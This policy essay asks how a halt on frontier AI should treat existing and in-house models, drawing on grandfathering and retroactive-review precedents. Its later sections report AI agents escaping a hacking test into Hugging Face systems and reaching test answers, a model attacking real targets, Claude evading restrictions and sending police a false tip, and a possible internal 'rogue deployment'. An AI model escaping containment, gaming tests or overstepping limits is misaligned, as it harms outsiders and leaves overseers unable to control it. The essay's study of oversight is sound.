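The basic objection is that a model's danger does not depend on its release date. An exemption would lift the burden of proof from the models most people use.

Supporters of a halt could reply that its purpose is to stop risk from growing. They can consistently exempt today's models if they think these are tolerable and the next ones may not be. The treaty on superintelligence drafted by machine intelligence researchers takes roughly this approach, letting people keep their existing AI applications. But anyone who thinks today's models are already too dangerous cannot accept such an exemption. Much of the disagreement over exemptions is therefore about how dangerous current models are, which better drafting won't resolve.

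The other objection is that an exemption makes old products more valuable, because their owners avoid a cost that new competitors must pay. Owners therefore keep these products longer and use them more. An exemption also encourages companies to release new products before the cut-off. Both effects could be stronger under a default halt than under ordinary regulation, since a newcomer without an accepted safety case could not enter the market at any price.

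### The EU's transition for general-purpose models

The EU already has a temporary exemption for existing AI models. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Paragraph 3 of *Article 111*, in the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of models placed on the market before that day until 2 August 2027 to comply. The July 2026 amendment did not change either date. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, therefore still has eight months of transition left, while a model first marketed in September 2025 had to comply immediately.

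The duties include technical documentation and a copyright policy, plus risk assessment for the most capable models. None requires providers to prove that a model is safe in order to keep selling it, so the exemption postpones much less than an exemption from a default halt would.

This may explain why the cut-off produced no obvious rush. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to gain two extra years. A company would surely have released its model five days earlier if missing the date had meant waiting indefinitely for a regulator's approval.

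The EU's exemption also matters less every month, because customers move to newer models that have to comply. But if a default halt kept new models off the market, the exempt ones would remain the most capable available for as long as it lasted.

Modified models complicate the transition. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, says that a modified model gets extra time to comply if both it and the original came on the market before 2 August 2025, and gets none if both came on the market afterwards. A model released after that date but based on one released before it fits neither case.

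Other parts of Article 111 give very different amounts of time. Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text had four months, until 2 December 2026, to add the required markings to systems already on the market. Older high-risk systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The cut-off for these systems is the day the high-risk rules start to apply, so when the EU postponed the rules, it also gave companies another sixteen months or two years to sell their first unit and gain the exemption. A default halt with the same wording would exempt more models each time the legislature delayed it.

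### Old power plants under the Clean Air Act

The US Clean Air Act includes an exemption with no end date. In 1977, Congress added New Source Review, a permit system that in effect required large new coal boilers at power stations to install scrubbers to remove sulphur dioxide. Existing boilers needed none unless their owners substantially modified them. The Environmental Protection Agency later estimated that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million.

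Bialek and colleagues recount that legislators expected the old plants to close on their own after about thirty years of operation. In 1977, Senator Howard Baker thought that most of the 200 coal plants that were more than twenty years old would be gone within 5 to 20 years. In 2018, over 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running.

Some boilers might have lasted that long without the exemption. To isolate the exemption's effect, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025), in *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, compared exempt boilers with regulated ones, accounting for states' own sulphur rules. They found that the exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. If those rates held steady, a boiler would last another 25 years on average without the exemption and more than 60 with it.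 Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. The extra sulphur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion in damage a year.

*The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) explains how such a rule can increase pollution in the short run if companies keep dirty plants open or run them harder instead of building clean ones. Huber (2011) adds that in extreme cases the environment ends up worse off than if the government had done nothing.

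Owners could also renew their plants piece by piece. For three decades, the environment agency tried to separate minor changes from those that should end the exemption. From 2002, the Bush administration let plants make many more changes without losing it. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, accept that this encouraged some useful modernisation, but argue that it discouraged other modernisation that companies would otherwise have carried out. They conclude that fairness cannot justify an exemption without significant limits. Shavell is more sympathetic to grandfathering in general, but he also faults this exemption for lasting so long and surviving major modifications.

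New power plants were cleaner than old ones, so every old plant that stayed open did avoidable harm. But new AI models are usually more capable than old ones and may be more dangerous, so keeping customers on Model A could be safer than letting them move to its successor. The precedent applies best to the extra running time. A developer that could not sell a new model would spend its money on getting more from Model A, with more servers, better tools and longer working time on each task. All of this can raise the risk even if the model's weights stay the same.

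### Tobacco companies and the 2007 cut-off

Congress chose the cutoff date more carefully in the Tobacco Control Act of 2009. Cigarettes and certain other products already on sale on 15 February 2007 were exempt from the new review. That date was more than two years before the Act passed, so no company could rush out a product to qualify.

But Congress gave products launched in the meantime a softer deadline. A product first sold after the 2007 date but before 22 March 2011 could stay on the market if its maker had filed a report by that day claiming that it was substantially equivalent to an older one. According to Notice & Comment's *Substantial Equivalence*, a post on a regulation blog, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received 26 such reports up to February 2011 and 3,491 in March. Companies had tried to get as many products as possible onto the market before the deadline.

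The date also determined whether a company could sell its product before the FDA ruled on it. Companies that filed in time could sell unless the FDA ruled against them, but those that filed even a day late had to wait for a favourable ruling. The FDA therefore gave the later applications priority over those for products already on sale. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in 2013 that even the initial checks had taken more than a year and a half for most reports.

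Camel Crush Bold, a cigarette with a menthol capsule, shows how a company could benefit. Its maker filed four days before the deadline but left out the most basic requirement, an older product for comparison. The FDA noticed almost immediately but gave the company until May 2013 to name one. The agency ordered the cigarette off the market in September 2015, four and a half years after the filing.

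In April 2018, the FDA (2018) published its results for the nearly 3,600 products. Companies had withdrawn 847 of the reports. The agency had found 107 products equivalent and 84 not equivalent, so it failed 44% of the products it judged. The failure rate for the whole group would probably have been lower, because the agency had started with the products that worried it most. It then removed about 1,500 of the less worrying products from review, and their makers could keep selling them without a ruling. The temporary permission to sell these products had become close to a permanent exemption because the agency had too much work.

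A rush would be easier in AI than in tobacco, because tobacco companies had to manufacture a cigarette, whereas an AI developer saves many versions of a model during training and could put them all on sale in an afternoon. If the exemption covered only released models, the developer of Model B would have a strong reason to release it the day before the cut-off, perhaps with its testing unfinished. The worst outcome would be a developer publishing weights early to beat the deadline, because the regulator could not undo the publication even if it later won the argument about the date.

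A cut-off in the past, like the tobacco law's date of February 2007, would prevent most of this. The natural choice is the day a government first announces the rule, and the law would need to avoid giving a softer deadline to models released between the announcement and the start date. Developers could still rush if they saw the announcement coming. Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, suggest using that foresight to encourage restraint. They modelled nearly 5,000 large fishing firms that expect future fishing rights. A scheme they call Reverse-Grandfathering, which rewards firms for holding back before the rule arrives, left far more fish in the sea than the usual allocation by past catch. An AI regulator might similarly promise earlier review to developers that had held back.

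### The 1986 freeze on machine guns

In the United States, civilians could legally own machine guns before 1986 if they registered them and paid a tax, usually $200. Congress then banned civilians from possessing machine guns, except those lawfully possessed before 19 May 1986. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, owners may keep these older guns or transfer them to other people. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has described the effect as a cap on civilian ownership at pre-1986 levels.

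Manufacturers knew in advance when the machine gun ban would take effect. Frank Iannamico recalled in a firearms trade magazine in 2017 that many "worked overtime making and registering machine guns", and that prices doubled overnight. An M16A1 rifle that cost about $500 before the ban now costs about as much as a new car.

After that rush, the freeze capped the number of guns that civilians could trade. Small Arms Review's *182,619* takes its title from an early official count of those guns and describes how the number falls every year. In one case, a widow asked the authorities to collect and destroy her husband's collection of nearly 100 guns. The Truth About Guns, a trade site, published a later count from the federal firearms agency of 175,977 in February 2016, a fall of almost 4% in about ten years. A permanent exemption was tolerable partly because nobody could add more guns to it.

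An exemption for an AI model would not limit the number of copies, because a copy of the weights is the same model. If Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights took up half a byte each, the file would be 1.4 terabytes, and a fast connection of ten gigabits per second could copy it in about twenty minutes. The EU's exemptions for whole types of product allow the number of exempt items to grow, while the American register of individual guns prevents this.

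Even the gun law had a weak point of this kind. Before the deadline, some manufacturers registered small parts that turn a semi-automatic rifle into a machine gun. These parts once sold for as little as $29 but now cost about as much as a complete M16. Many enthusiasts prefer them because one registered part fits any number of suitable rifles, so the owner can replace the rifle and keep the exemption. A developer could likewise build Model A into new products year after year, each with better tools and more independence, while leaving the weights unchanged from the start date.

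For a hosted model, the regulator could imitate a frozen stock by limiting the computing power the developer uses to run it. A reasonable limit would be the amount in use on the cut-off date, with room for emergencies. The developer has records of this amount, and inspectors could check them against the number of chips in its data centres. The limit would also reduce the reward for keeping an exempt model in service, since the developer could not expand the business without writing a safety case. Nobody could apply the limit to the scattered copies of Model D, so an exemption for Model D would also cover every copy that people make after the start date.

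## Requiring safety cases for models already in service

A legislature that does not want to exempt existing models can make them pass the same test as new ones. In a retroactive review, developers have to submit a safety case for each model already in service and withdraw any model whose case the regulator does not accept. The strictest version would switch off every frontier model on the start date and let each one return once the regulator accepted its case. A milder version would let the models keep running while the regulator reviewed the cases. Britain chose the milder version for its offshore oil and gas industry in the 1990s.

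### How Britain reviewed its oil platforms

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a judge, recommended that every offshore installation be required to have a safety case accepted by the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* made this law. More than 200 platforms and rigs were already operating, so the government had to decide how to move them to the new rules. A default halt could copy most of the steps in that transition.

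Existing installations could operate without an accepted case until 30 November 1995 if their operators had submitted one, as the HSE inspector Baily (1996) explained in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. An AI regulator could grant similar provisional permission with conditions attached. Model A might stay in service if its developer reported incidents, added no new uses and kept within a cap on computing power like the one suggested above for exempt models.

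Safety cases for existing offshore installations were due by 30 November 1993, six months after the regulations took effect and about a year after the government made them. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) counted 216 cases, all filed on time. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. PRESSING CAMPAIGN TO IMPROVE OFFSHORE SAFETY* (1994) reported 215, one of which came from Norway a day late. Shell's operating company had to write 29 cases, each 300 to 400 pages long and costing £1 million to £1.5 million. AI developers could probably file faster, at least if they already do this kind of work. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, described its models as they stood in mid-July.

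HSE and the industry agreed on 61 "exemplar" safety cases for HSE to assess early, including at least one from each operator, so that companies could use the comments to improve their other cases and assessors could practise on different types of installation. An AI regulator would have a stronger reason to start with the most dangerous models, meaning the most capable ones and those that act with least supervision. Starting with the most capable model from each developer could give it some of the benefits of both approaches.

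Operators had to show that they had reduced the risk of major accidents to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". In British law, this means taking every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This standard alone would be too lenient for AI, because a developer could pass with a high-risk model if nobody knew how to make it safer. HSE also expected operators to show that the remaining risk was tolerable. A default halt would need a similar upper limit on risk, such as the ceilings that Wasil and colleagues proposed.

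When HSE's assessors found a problem, they sent the operator an "issue note". By March 1995 they had sent 13 notes of the most serious kind, which the operator had to resolve before HSE could accept the case, and 575 of the next kind, which might prevent acceptance. HSE promised not to reject any case before the operator had a chance to answer. An operator whose case was rejected could ask HSE's governing body to review the decision.

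In the last step, operating an installation without an accepted case became an offence after 30 November 1995, even if the operator had filed on time and HSE had been slow. HSE made assessing the existing installations its offshore division's highest priority.

### A review that refused nobody

By 31 March 1995, with eight months left, HSE had planned to accept 118 safety cases but had accepted only 89. By the end of November it had accepted 225, a few more than operators had filed by the original deadline, and it refused none.

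That record could mean the review was a formality. An agency that has to choose between accepting a weak case and closing an oilfield will be tempted to accept the case, and HSE approved well over half of the cases in the last eight months. Baily acknowledges there was too little time to finish all the necessary improvements, so HSE accepted many cases on the basis of a promised programme of work. In a sample HSE examined, only about 10% of issue notes led to tangible safety improvements, and the rest led to clearer explanations or extra information.

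But the review did change things offshore. One company could not show that the risks on its drilling rig were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading it, so it withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig in British waters. Other operators replaced mooring lines, protected escape routes from fire and improved emergency power supplies. HSE put the industry's cost of complying at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Operators also knew that assessors would read their cases closely, so many must have fixed problems before filing.

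HSE's best evidence on risk comes from 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough figures to compare. The planned improvements would reduce the expected number of deaths across all 13 from 4 a year to 1.19. These are estimates based on the operators' own data, and HSE warned that the regulations were probably not the only cause of the fall. Three of the older platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. This partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that a safety case should begin with the first design decisions, because the review apparently did most good on platforms that nobody could redesign from the beginning.

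### Drugs and chemicals that stayed on sale

Since 1938, American drug companies had been required to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. In October 1962, Congress added a requirement to prove effectiveness and extended it to drugs already approved, after a two-year grace period. In 1964 the FDA told manufacturers to report on their older drugs, but they did not comply, and their trade association sued. In 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to examine the evidence. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, thirty panels of six experts reviewed about 3,400 drugs with some 16,000 approved uses. When the panels finished in 1969, they had found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed.

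The FDA then had to act on the findings, which took much longer. It gave companies another 12 months to find evidence for drugs it rated "probably effective" and six months for those it rated "possibly effective", and sales continued in the meantime. Public health groups sued over the delay. In *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972), the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that 814 of the panels' 2,824 reports were still awaiting evaluation in February 1972, seven months after the agency had expected to publish them all. Some manufacturers had not asked for a hearing within the 30 days allowed, yet the FDA had left their drugs on the market. The judge ruled that the FDA could not extend the grace period Congress had chosen, and decided to set the agency a deadline.

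By 1984 the FDA had completed 98% of its review and concluded that about a third of the drugs were ineffective. *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) reproduces the agency's figure of about 2,225 products that worked for at least one use. The review also covered copies and close variants, which the FDA estimated at five for every drug the panels had examined. A finding about one product therefore applied to several others, and an AI regulator could likewise apply one finding to near-identical versions of a model.

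The final 2% has been very hard to finish. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* records a final decision on 27 May 2026 about hormone tablets whose case number dates from 1976. Five proceedings are still open, and the drugs involved may stay on sale until those proceedings end.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 did much less about existing products. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began reviewing new chemicals in 1979, about 62,000 were already in commerce, and companies did not have to show that these were safe. Before the EPA could order tests, it generally had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were substantially exposed to it. Regulators often need test results to know whether a chemical is risky, so this requirement was close to circular. *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson 2009), the GAO's testimony to Congress, reports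 that each testing rule took two to ten years to complete and that the EPA had required tests for only about 200 chemicals.

Restricting a chemical was harder still. Stephenson counted five existing chemicals that the EPA had regulated since 1976. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* (2026) counts only one final, enforceable rule in the Act's first 40 years, on industrial chemicals called PCBs. The EPA spent ten years on a rule to phase out most uses of asbestos, which it had long considered a cause of cancer. A federal appeals court threw out most of the rule in 1991 because the agency had not supported it with "substantial evidence".

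Congress reformed the Act in 2016 and gave the EPA deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals, starting with ten. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency defined the scope of all ten reviews on time but missed every later deadline except one. The EPA mainly blamed a shortage of staff. Bloomberg Government's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026) reports that the agency was still missing deadlines that year, and that one missed deadline left states free to regulate more than a dozen chemicals.

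### Why some reviews finish

The number of products explains part of the difference. HSE had about 220 cases to read, whereas the EPA started with 62,000 chemicals. But the EPA also failed to finish reviewing just ten chemicals on time, so a short list and a deadline are not enough to ensure that reviews finish on schedule.

What happens at the deadline matters more. An oil company without an accepted case by then would have had to stop production, so it had good reason to answer HSE's questions quickly. A drug company could keep selling while its case was open, so it gained from each extension and hearing. After 2016, a missed deadline embarrassed the EPA but did not take a chemical off the market. If Model A may stay in service until the regulator decides, its developer will want the decision to take as long as possible.

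The same 1962 drug law required companies to wait for the FDA to approve a new drug. Before it, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened. Requiring approval is the natural choice for a default halt, since treating a regulator's silence as consent would lift the burden of proof from the developer. But it is harsh on a developer that files a good case on time with an understaffed regulator. A fair compromise might allow one short extension, with published reasons and no growth in the model's use, after which the model would have to go offline unless it had been approved.

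A hard deadline also pressures the regulator to approve weak cases. An AI regulator would feel this pressure at least as strongly as HSE did if every leading model faced shutdown on the same day. Staggered deadlines would help because the regulator could refuse one model while customers still had others to move to. Promised improvements should also have deadlines, and permission should end if the developer misses them.

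Offshore companies also started work before the law required it, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. No drafter can supply that kind of motivation. According to Oil & Gas Journal, the industry spent about £1 billion immediately after the disaster, and six operators volunteered for trial safety cases. AI developers have had no comparable disaster to prompt them to prepare for a review, although some write voluntary risk reports that serve a similar purpose to those trial cases.

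### Whether today's models would pass

North Sea operators could often answer an objection by installing equipment, such as a new gas separator. AI developers have fewer dependable remedies, so it matters more whether their models would pass as they are.

The best available evidence is the October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues at METR. They examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also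 led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Whether Anthropic's July models would have passed this part of the review depends on the standard of proof. They would have passed if the regulator only had to think the risk was more likely than not to be low, but failed if Anthropic had to show with high confidence that they were not misaligned. They would probably also have failed a test that capped the risk at a level as strict as one in 100,000, because careful reviewers' best guess isn't precise enough to show that the risk is that low. A full safety case would also have to cover other dangers, including biological weapons.

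A safety argument based on a model's limited capability usually weakens over time, and a halt would slow this. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in Bowman and colleagues, but had raised its rating to "low" by August 2026 as its models improved. Under a halt, Model A's weights would no longer change, so an argument that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe could stay valid for longer, provided that the regulator also limited improvements in the tools around it. The argument is therefore more useful in a retroactive review than it is for new models, although it does not work for a model that is already capable enough to be dangerous.

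Some weaknesses in a safety case are also much easier to repair than others. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, reviews lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, a lapse that better monitoring can keep from happening again. In another, training exposed the models' written reasoning to grading pressure. Developers read this reasoning to check what a model is doing, and a model graded on it may learn to write what the grader prefers, which would make the reasoning less reliable as evidence. Since monitoring cannot undo that training, the developer might have to retrain the model from an earlier version, which a halt could forbid.

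A regulator might deal with an inadequate safety case the way METR dealt with an earlier Anthropic report. After its critical review of the February report's section on automated research, METR published an updated review that allowed for changes it expected in the public version. Exchanges like this can improve a document considerably. But HSE's sample of issue notes illustrates that improving the document does not necessarily make an installation safer, and the same would be true of a model.

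A regulator would probably let most of today's leading models stay in service under a lenient standard, but would have to withdraw at least some of them under a demanding one.

### What withdrawal would involve

A regulator could require the developer of a model whose safety case fails to close the model to customers, stop its own staff from using it, or delete the weights.

Closing customer access ends misuse by customers and can be reversed within hours. It has no effect on risks inside the company, such as a model sabotaging the research it is helping with. Ending internal use deals with those risks, but inspectors would find it harder to check because the weights would still be on the company's servers. Only deletion also removes the risk of theft, but it is irreversible if the developer has destroyed every copy. It would also prevent researchers from finding out what was wrong with the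 model and make an appeal pointless.

A sensible law would therefore use deletion as a last resort. A developer whose safety case failed could end outside access and stop internal use but keep the weights in secure storage, where approved researchers could still test them. The regulator would order deletion only if the developer could not keep them secure.

The United States carried out a withdrawal of this kind in June 2026. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models in service. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. American law can treat giving such technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered foreigners in the country, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Xinhua's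 *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), Anthropic said it would have to disable both models abruptly for all its customers. The order did not restrict American customers, but they lost access too, presumably because the company could not reliably check its users' nationalities.

The government was worried about cybersecurity (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). The Commerce Department reviewed the matter while the models were offline and lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic began to restore access on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

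The episode shows that a government can take a leading hosted model out of service almost immediately, and that the developer can restore it as quickly, because the weights never leave its control. The order also applied to some of the company's own staff. It was stricter than the North Sea review in one respect, because the models stayed off while officials examined them.

The June order is weaker evidence about the cost of a default halt. Customers who had built either model into their work had to find a replacement with no warning, and Anthropic lost the use of its best products for almost three weeks. But the order named only two models from one company. Customers could switch to older Claude models or to a competitor's, and they had some reason to hope the ban would be short. A default halt could remove those alternatives too, possibly for years, so its total cost would be much more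 than the cost in June multiplied by the number of models.

Some of the disruption in June came from how the order was written. It took effect immediately and restricted users by nationality, a rule Anthropic could apply only by shutting out everyone. An order under a retroactive review could give ordinary customers a few weeks' notice unless the danger was urgent. It could also make exceptions for hospitals or electricity companies that needed longer to switch.

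### Legal objections to a retroactive rule

A company that had obeyed the law when it trained and released Model A would probably object that the government was changing the rules afterwards. In the United States, it could raise this objection through three different legal claims.

One objection is that the rule is an ex post facto law, a kind of retroactive punishment that the Constitution forbids. Since *Calder v. Bull* (1798), the Supreme Court has applied the ban only to punishment, and an order to withdraw a model is ordinarily a regulation. A penalty for ignoring the order would be lawful for the same reason as the penalty in the Georgia liquor case described earlier. A retroactive review would violate the ban if it fined Anthropic for having offered Fable 5 in 2026 without a safety case.

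Courts also hesitate to apply a civil law to the past unless the legislature clearly says so. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court asked whether a new law attaches new legal consequences to events already completed. It added that a law is not retroactive merely because it upsets expectations based on the old one. If the law requires an accepted safety case for each day a model operates after the start date, it regulates future operation, even though the model is old. Congress could remove most of the remaining doubt by stating that the requirement covers models released earlier.

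Fair notice means that people must have a reasonable chance to learn what the law requires and to comply. A filing deadline and a period of provisional permission would largely provide this. In the drug case, the judge had little sympathy for manufacturers that wanted more time, because they had known about the new requirement for at least four years. AI developers would have much less time, but the early warnings described above would count against them. People who only downloaded an open-weight model would have a stronger claim that they lacked notice. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had failed to register with the police as a former convict, because nothing suggested that she knew of the duty. Criminal penalties for merely keeping a model file would be legally safer if they applied only after a warning.

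The third claim is that the government has taken private property and must pay for it. Owners have often lost when a regulation stopped a harmful use. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer had built his brewery legally before the state banned alcohol, and the ban cut its value from $10,000 to at most $2,500. The Supreme Court held that Kansas owed him nothing. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court upheld a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, even feathers acquired legally before the ban, partly because the owners could keep the objects. A developer that may no longer sell access to Model A but may keep the weights is in a similar position.

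An order to delete the weights would raise a harder question, though the government might win that case too. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's order that landowners cut down red cedars carrying a disease that was killing nearby apple orchards. The owners received nothing for the lost value of the trees. The government's position would be much weaker if it took the weights for its own use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court required compensation when the government took part of a farmer's raisin crop, and distinguished this from a limit on what he could sell.

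The safety case could also lead to a takings claim, because it would contain trade secrets about training and security. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing a company's secret data could be a taking if the government had promised to keep it confidential. Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted later, when it already knew the conditions. The statute should therefore specify, before the filing deadline, what the regulator may publish and whom it may consult.

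Given these precedents, courts would probably uphold a carefully written review of hosted models, although a company could still argue that a particular withdrawal went too far. Courts weigh the economic loss and the owner's reasonable expectations, and withdrawing a leading AI model would destroy more value in a day than almost any regulation has. Publishers of open weights could also object on free speech grounds.

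## Existing models used inside the companies that built them

If the law covered only models available to customers, a retroactive review would not include Model B, which its developer has never released. A ban on new training would not restrict the use of Model B, because it has already been trained. Under either rule, the developer could run as many copies of Model B as its data centres can hold.

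A halt on training would give a frontier company a strong reason to run Model B internally, because its chips would be idle and its research staff could not start their next large run. Model B could write training software, generate training data and try out ideas in experiments too small for the rule to cover. In August, Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 for the first two tasks. Amodei's proposed waiting period would only delay such work.

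The Sanders and Casar bill avoids this gap by treating internal use as deployment. A default halt could do the same and let the developer keep using Model B only with an accepted safety case. The contents of that case depend on whether Model B is finished or still in training on the start date.

### A model still in training

A large training run takes months, so some developers will be partway through one whenever the rule begins. Stopping a run is technically easy because developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they can restart after hardware failures. Interruptions are common, and Meta recorded 419 unexpected ones in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model. A run that stops when the rule begins can resume from its last checkpoint once the regulator allows it.

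Exempting runs already under way would be a mistake, because a training run has no natural end. A developer could start one in the week before the halt and claim that everything it did to the weights over the next two years was part of the same run. Stopping every run at its latest checkpoint and treating that checkpoint as an in-house model would be safer. Some checkpoints would already be capable, and a short finishing phase can make a half-trained model much more useful, so the law should specify whether developers may complete it.

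A safety case for continuing the run has to cover a model that does not exist yet. Evaluators can test the checkpoint, but they have to predict what further training will add, which is easier when the steps are shorter. Suppose a developer has completed 60% of a planned run of 10^26 operations. The hypothetical safety case in Buhl and colleagues allowed 10^25 operations of further training. Under the same limit, the regulator could approve the rest of the run in four steps, with new tests before each one.

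The case would also have to cover harm during training. In reinforcement learning, a model often uses real software tools, and it can misuse them long before it is finished. The developer would need to show that the model could not escape its training environment and that outsiders could not steal the checkpoints. The developer should also commit in advance to stop training if tests give specified results.

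Outside evaluators could check part of this. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and gave the model five tasks, one of them a budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR mainly tested whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and did not assess its alignment. It drafted the summary of its findings, but Anthropic could review and edit it. At ten business days each, four such checks would keep a training run idle for eight working weeks and still leave most of the safety case unexamined.

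### A finished model in internal use

Employees can give a model access that no customer could, such as access to the company's code, its computing clusters and the training of the model's successor. A safety case for Model B would therefore need less evidence about misuse by strangers and more about what the model could do with this access.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the best outside evidence, a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents in use inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without anyone knowing. METR did not conclude that any had done so, but under a default halt the developer would have to rebut the possibility.

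To do that, it would have to list the systems its agents can reach, record what they do there, and show how quickly somebody would notice and stop an agent that misbehaved. The case should also describe the research the model works on and how much it speeds that research up, which a safety case for a customer-facing service would hardly need.

Only people with access to the company can check such claims. METR's study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic involved the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks, and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

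Anthropic had also reserved the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That is a good reason to withhold evidence from the public, but not from a regulator. Inspectors would need a legal right to see everything and a legal duty to keep it secret. The US nuclear regulator stations inspectors permanently at power plants, and a similar arrangement might suit the few companies that have frontier models.

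### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when agents got out of the test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI had kept in-house. The agents, which were running with reduced restrictions, exploited a chain of weaknesses in several organisations' systems, obtained credentials, and reached the solutions to the test they were taking. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions.

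OpenAI had some warning before the breach. According to its technical report on the incident, agents had used Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, to communicate with one another in May. In early July they compromised the program and caused an outage, then escaped through a separate, previously unknown flaw in it. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, which cites this as a reason for the bill. The sponsors want their new department to monitor frontier systems at every stage, including when unreleased models are being tested.

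Anthropic had similar incidents in its own hacking exercises. Its researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, and the model still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. In its September assessment, Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude that kept working on its assigned exercise and did not hide what it had done. The company thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

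A second disclosure made that reassurance less convincing. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police marked it as spam, but objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

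These incidents are strong evidence that testing can harm outsiders. They are weaker evidence about everyday work inside a company, because the most serious ones happened when people had asked the models to hack. A default halt would still have to permit the kind of testing that went wrong in July, because a developer cannot write a safety case without testing for the most harmful things its model can do.

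A regulator could attach conditions to the permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company built after the incidents to look for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched the records of its recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking out of a properly enclosed environment to reach outside systems, but it found several environments with faulty settings that models had made use of. The regulator could require a similar classifier and a similar search of records before anyone tests a frontier model's hacking ability.

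### The EU's exemption for research

By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power here, because the AI Act exempts research.

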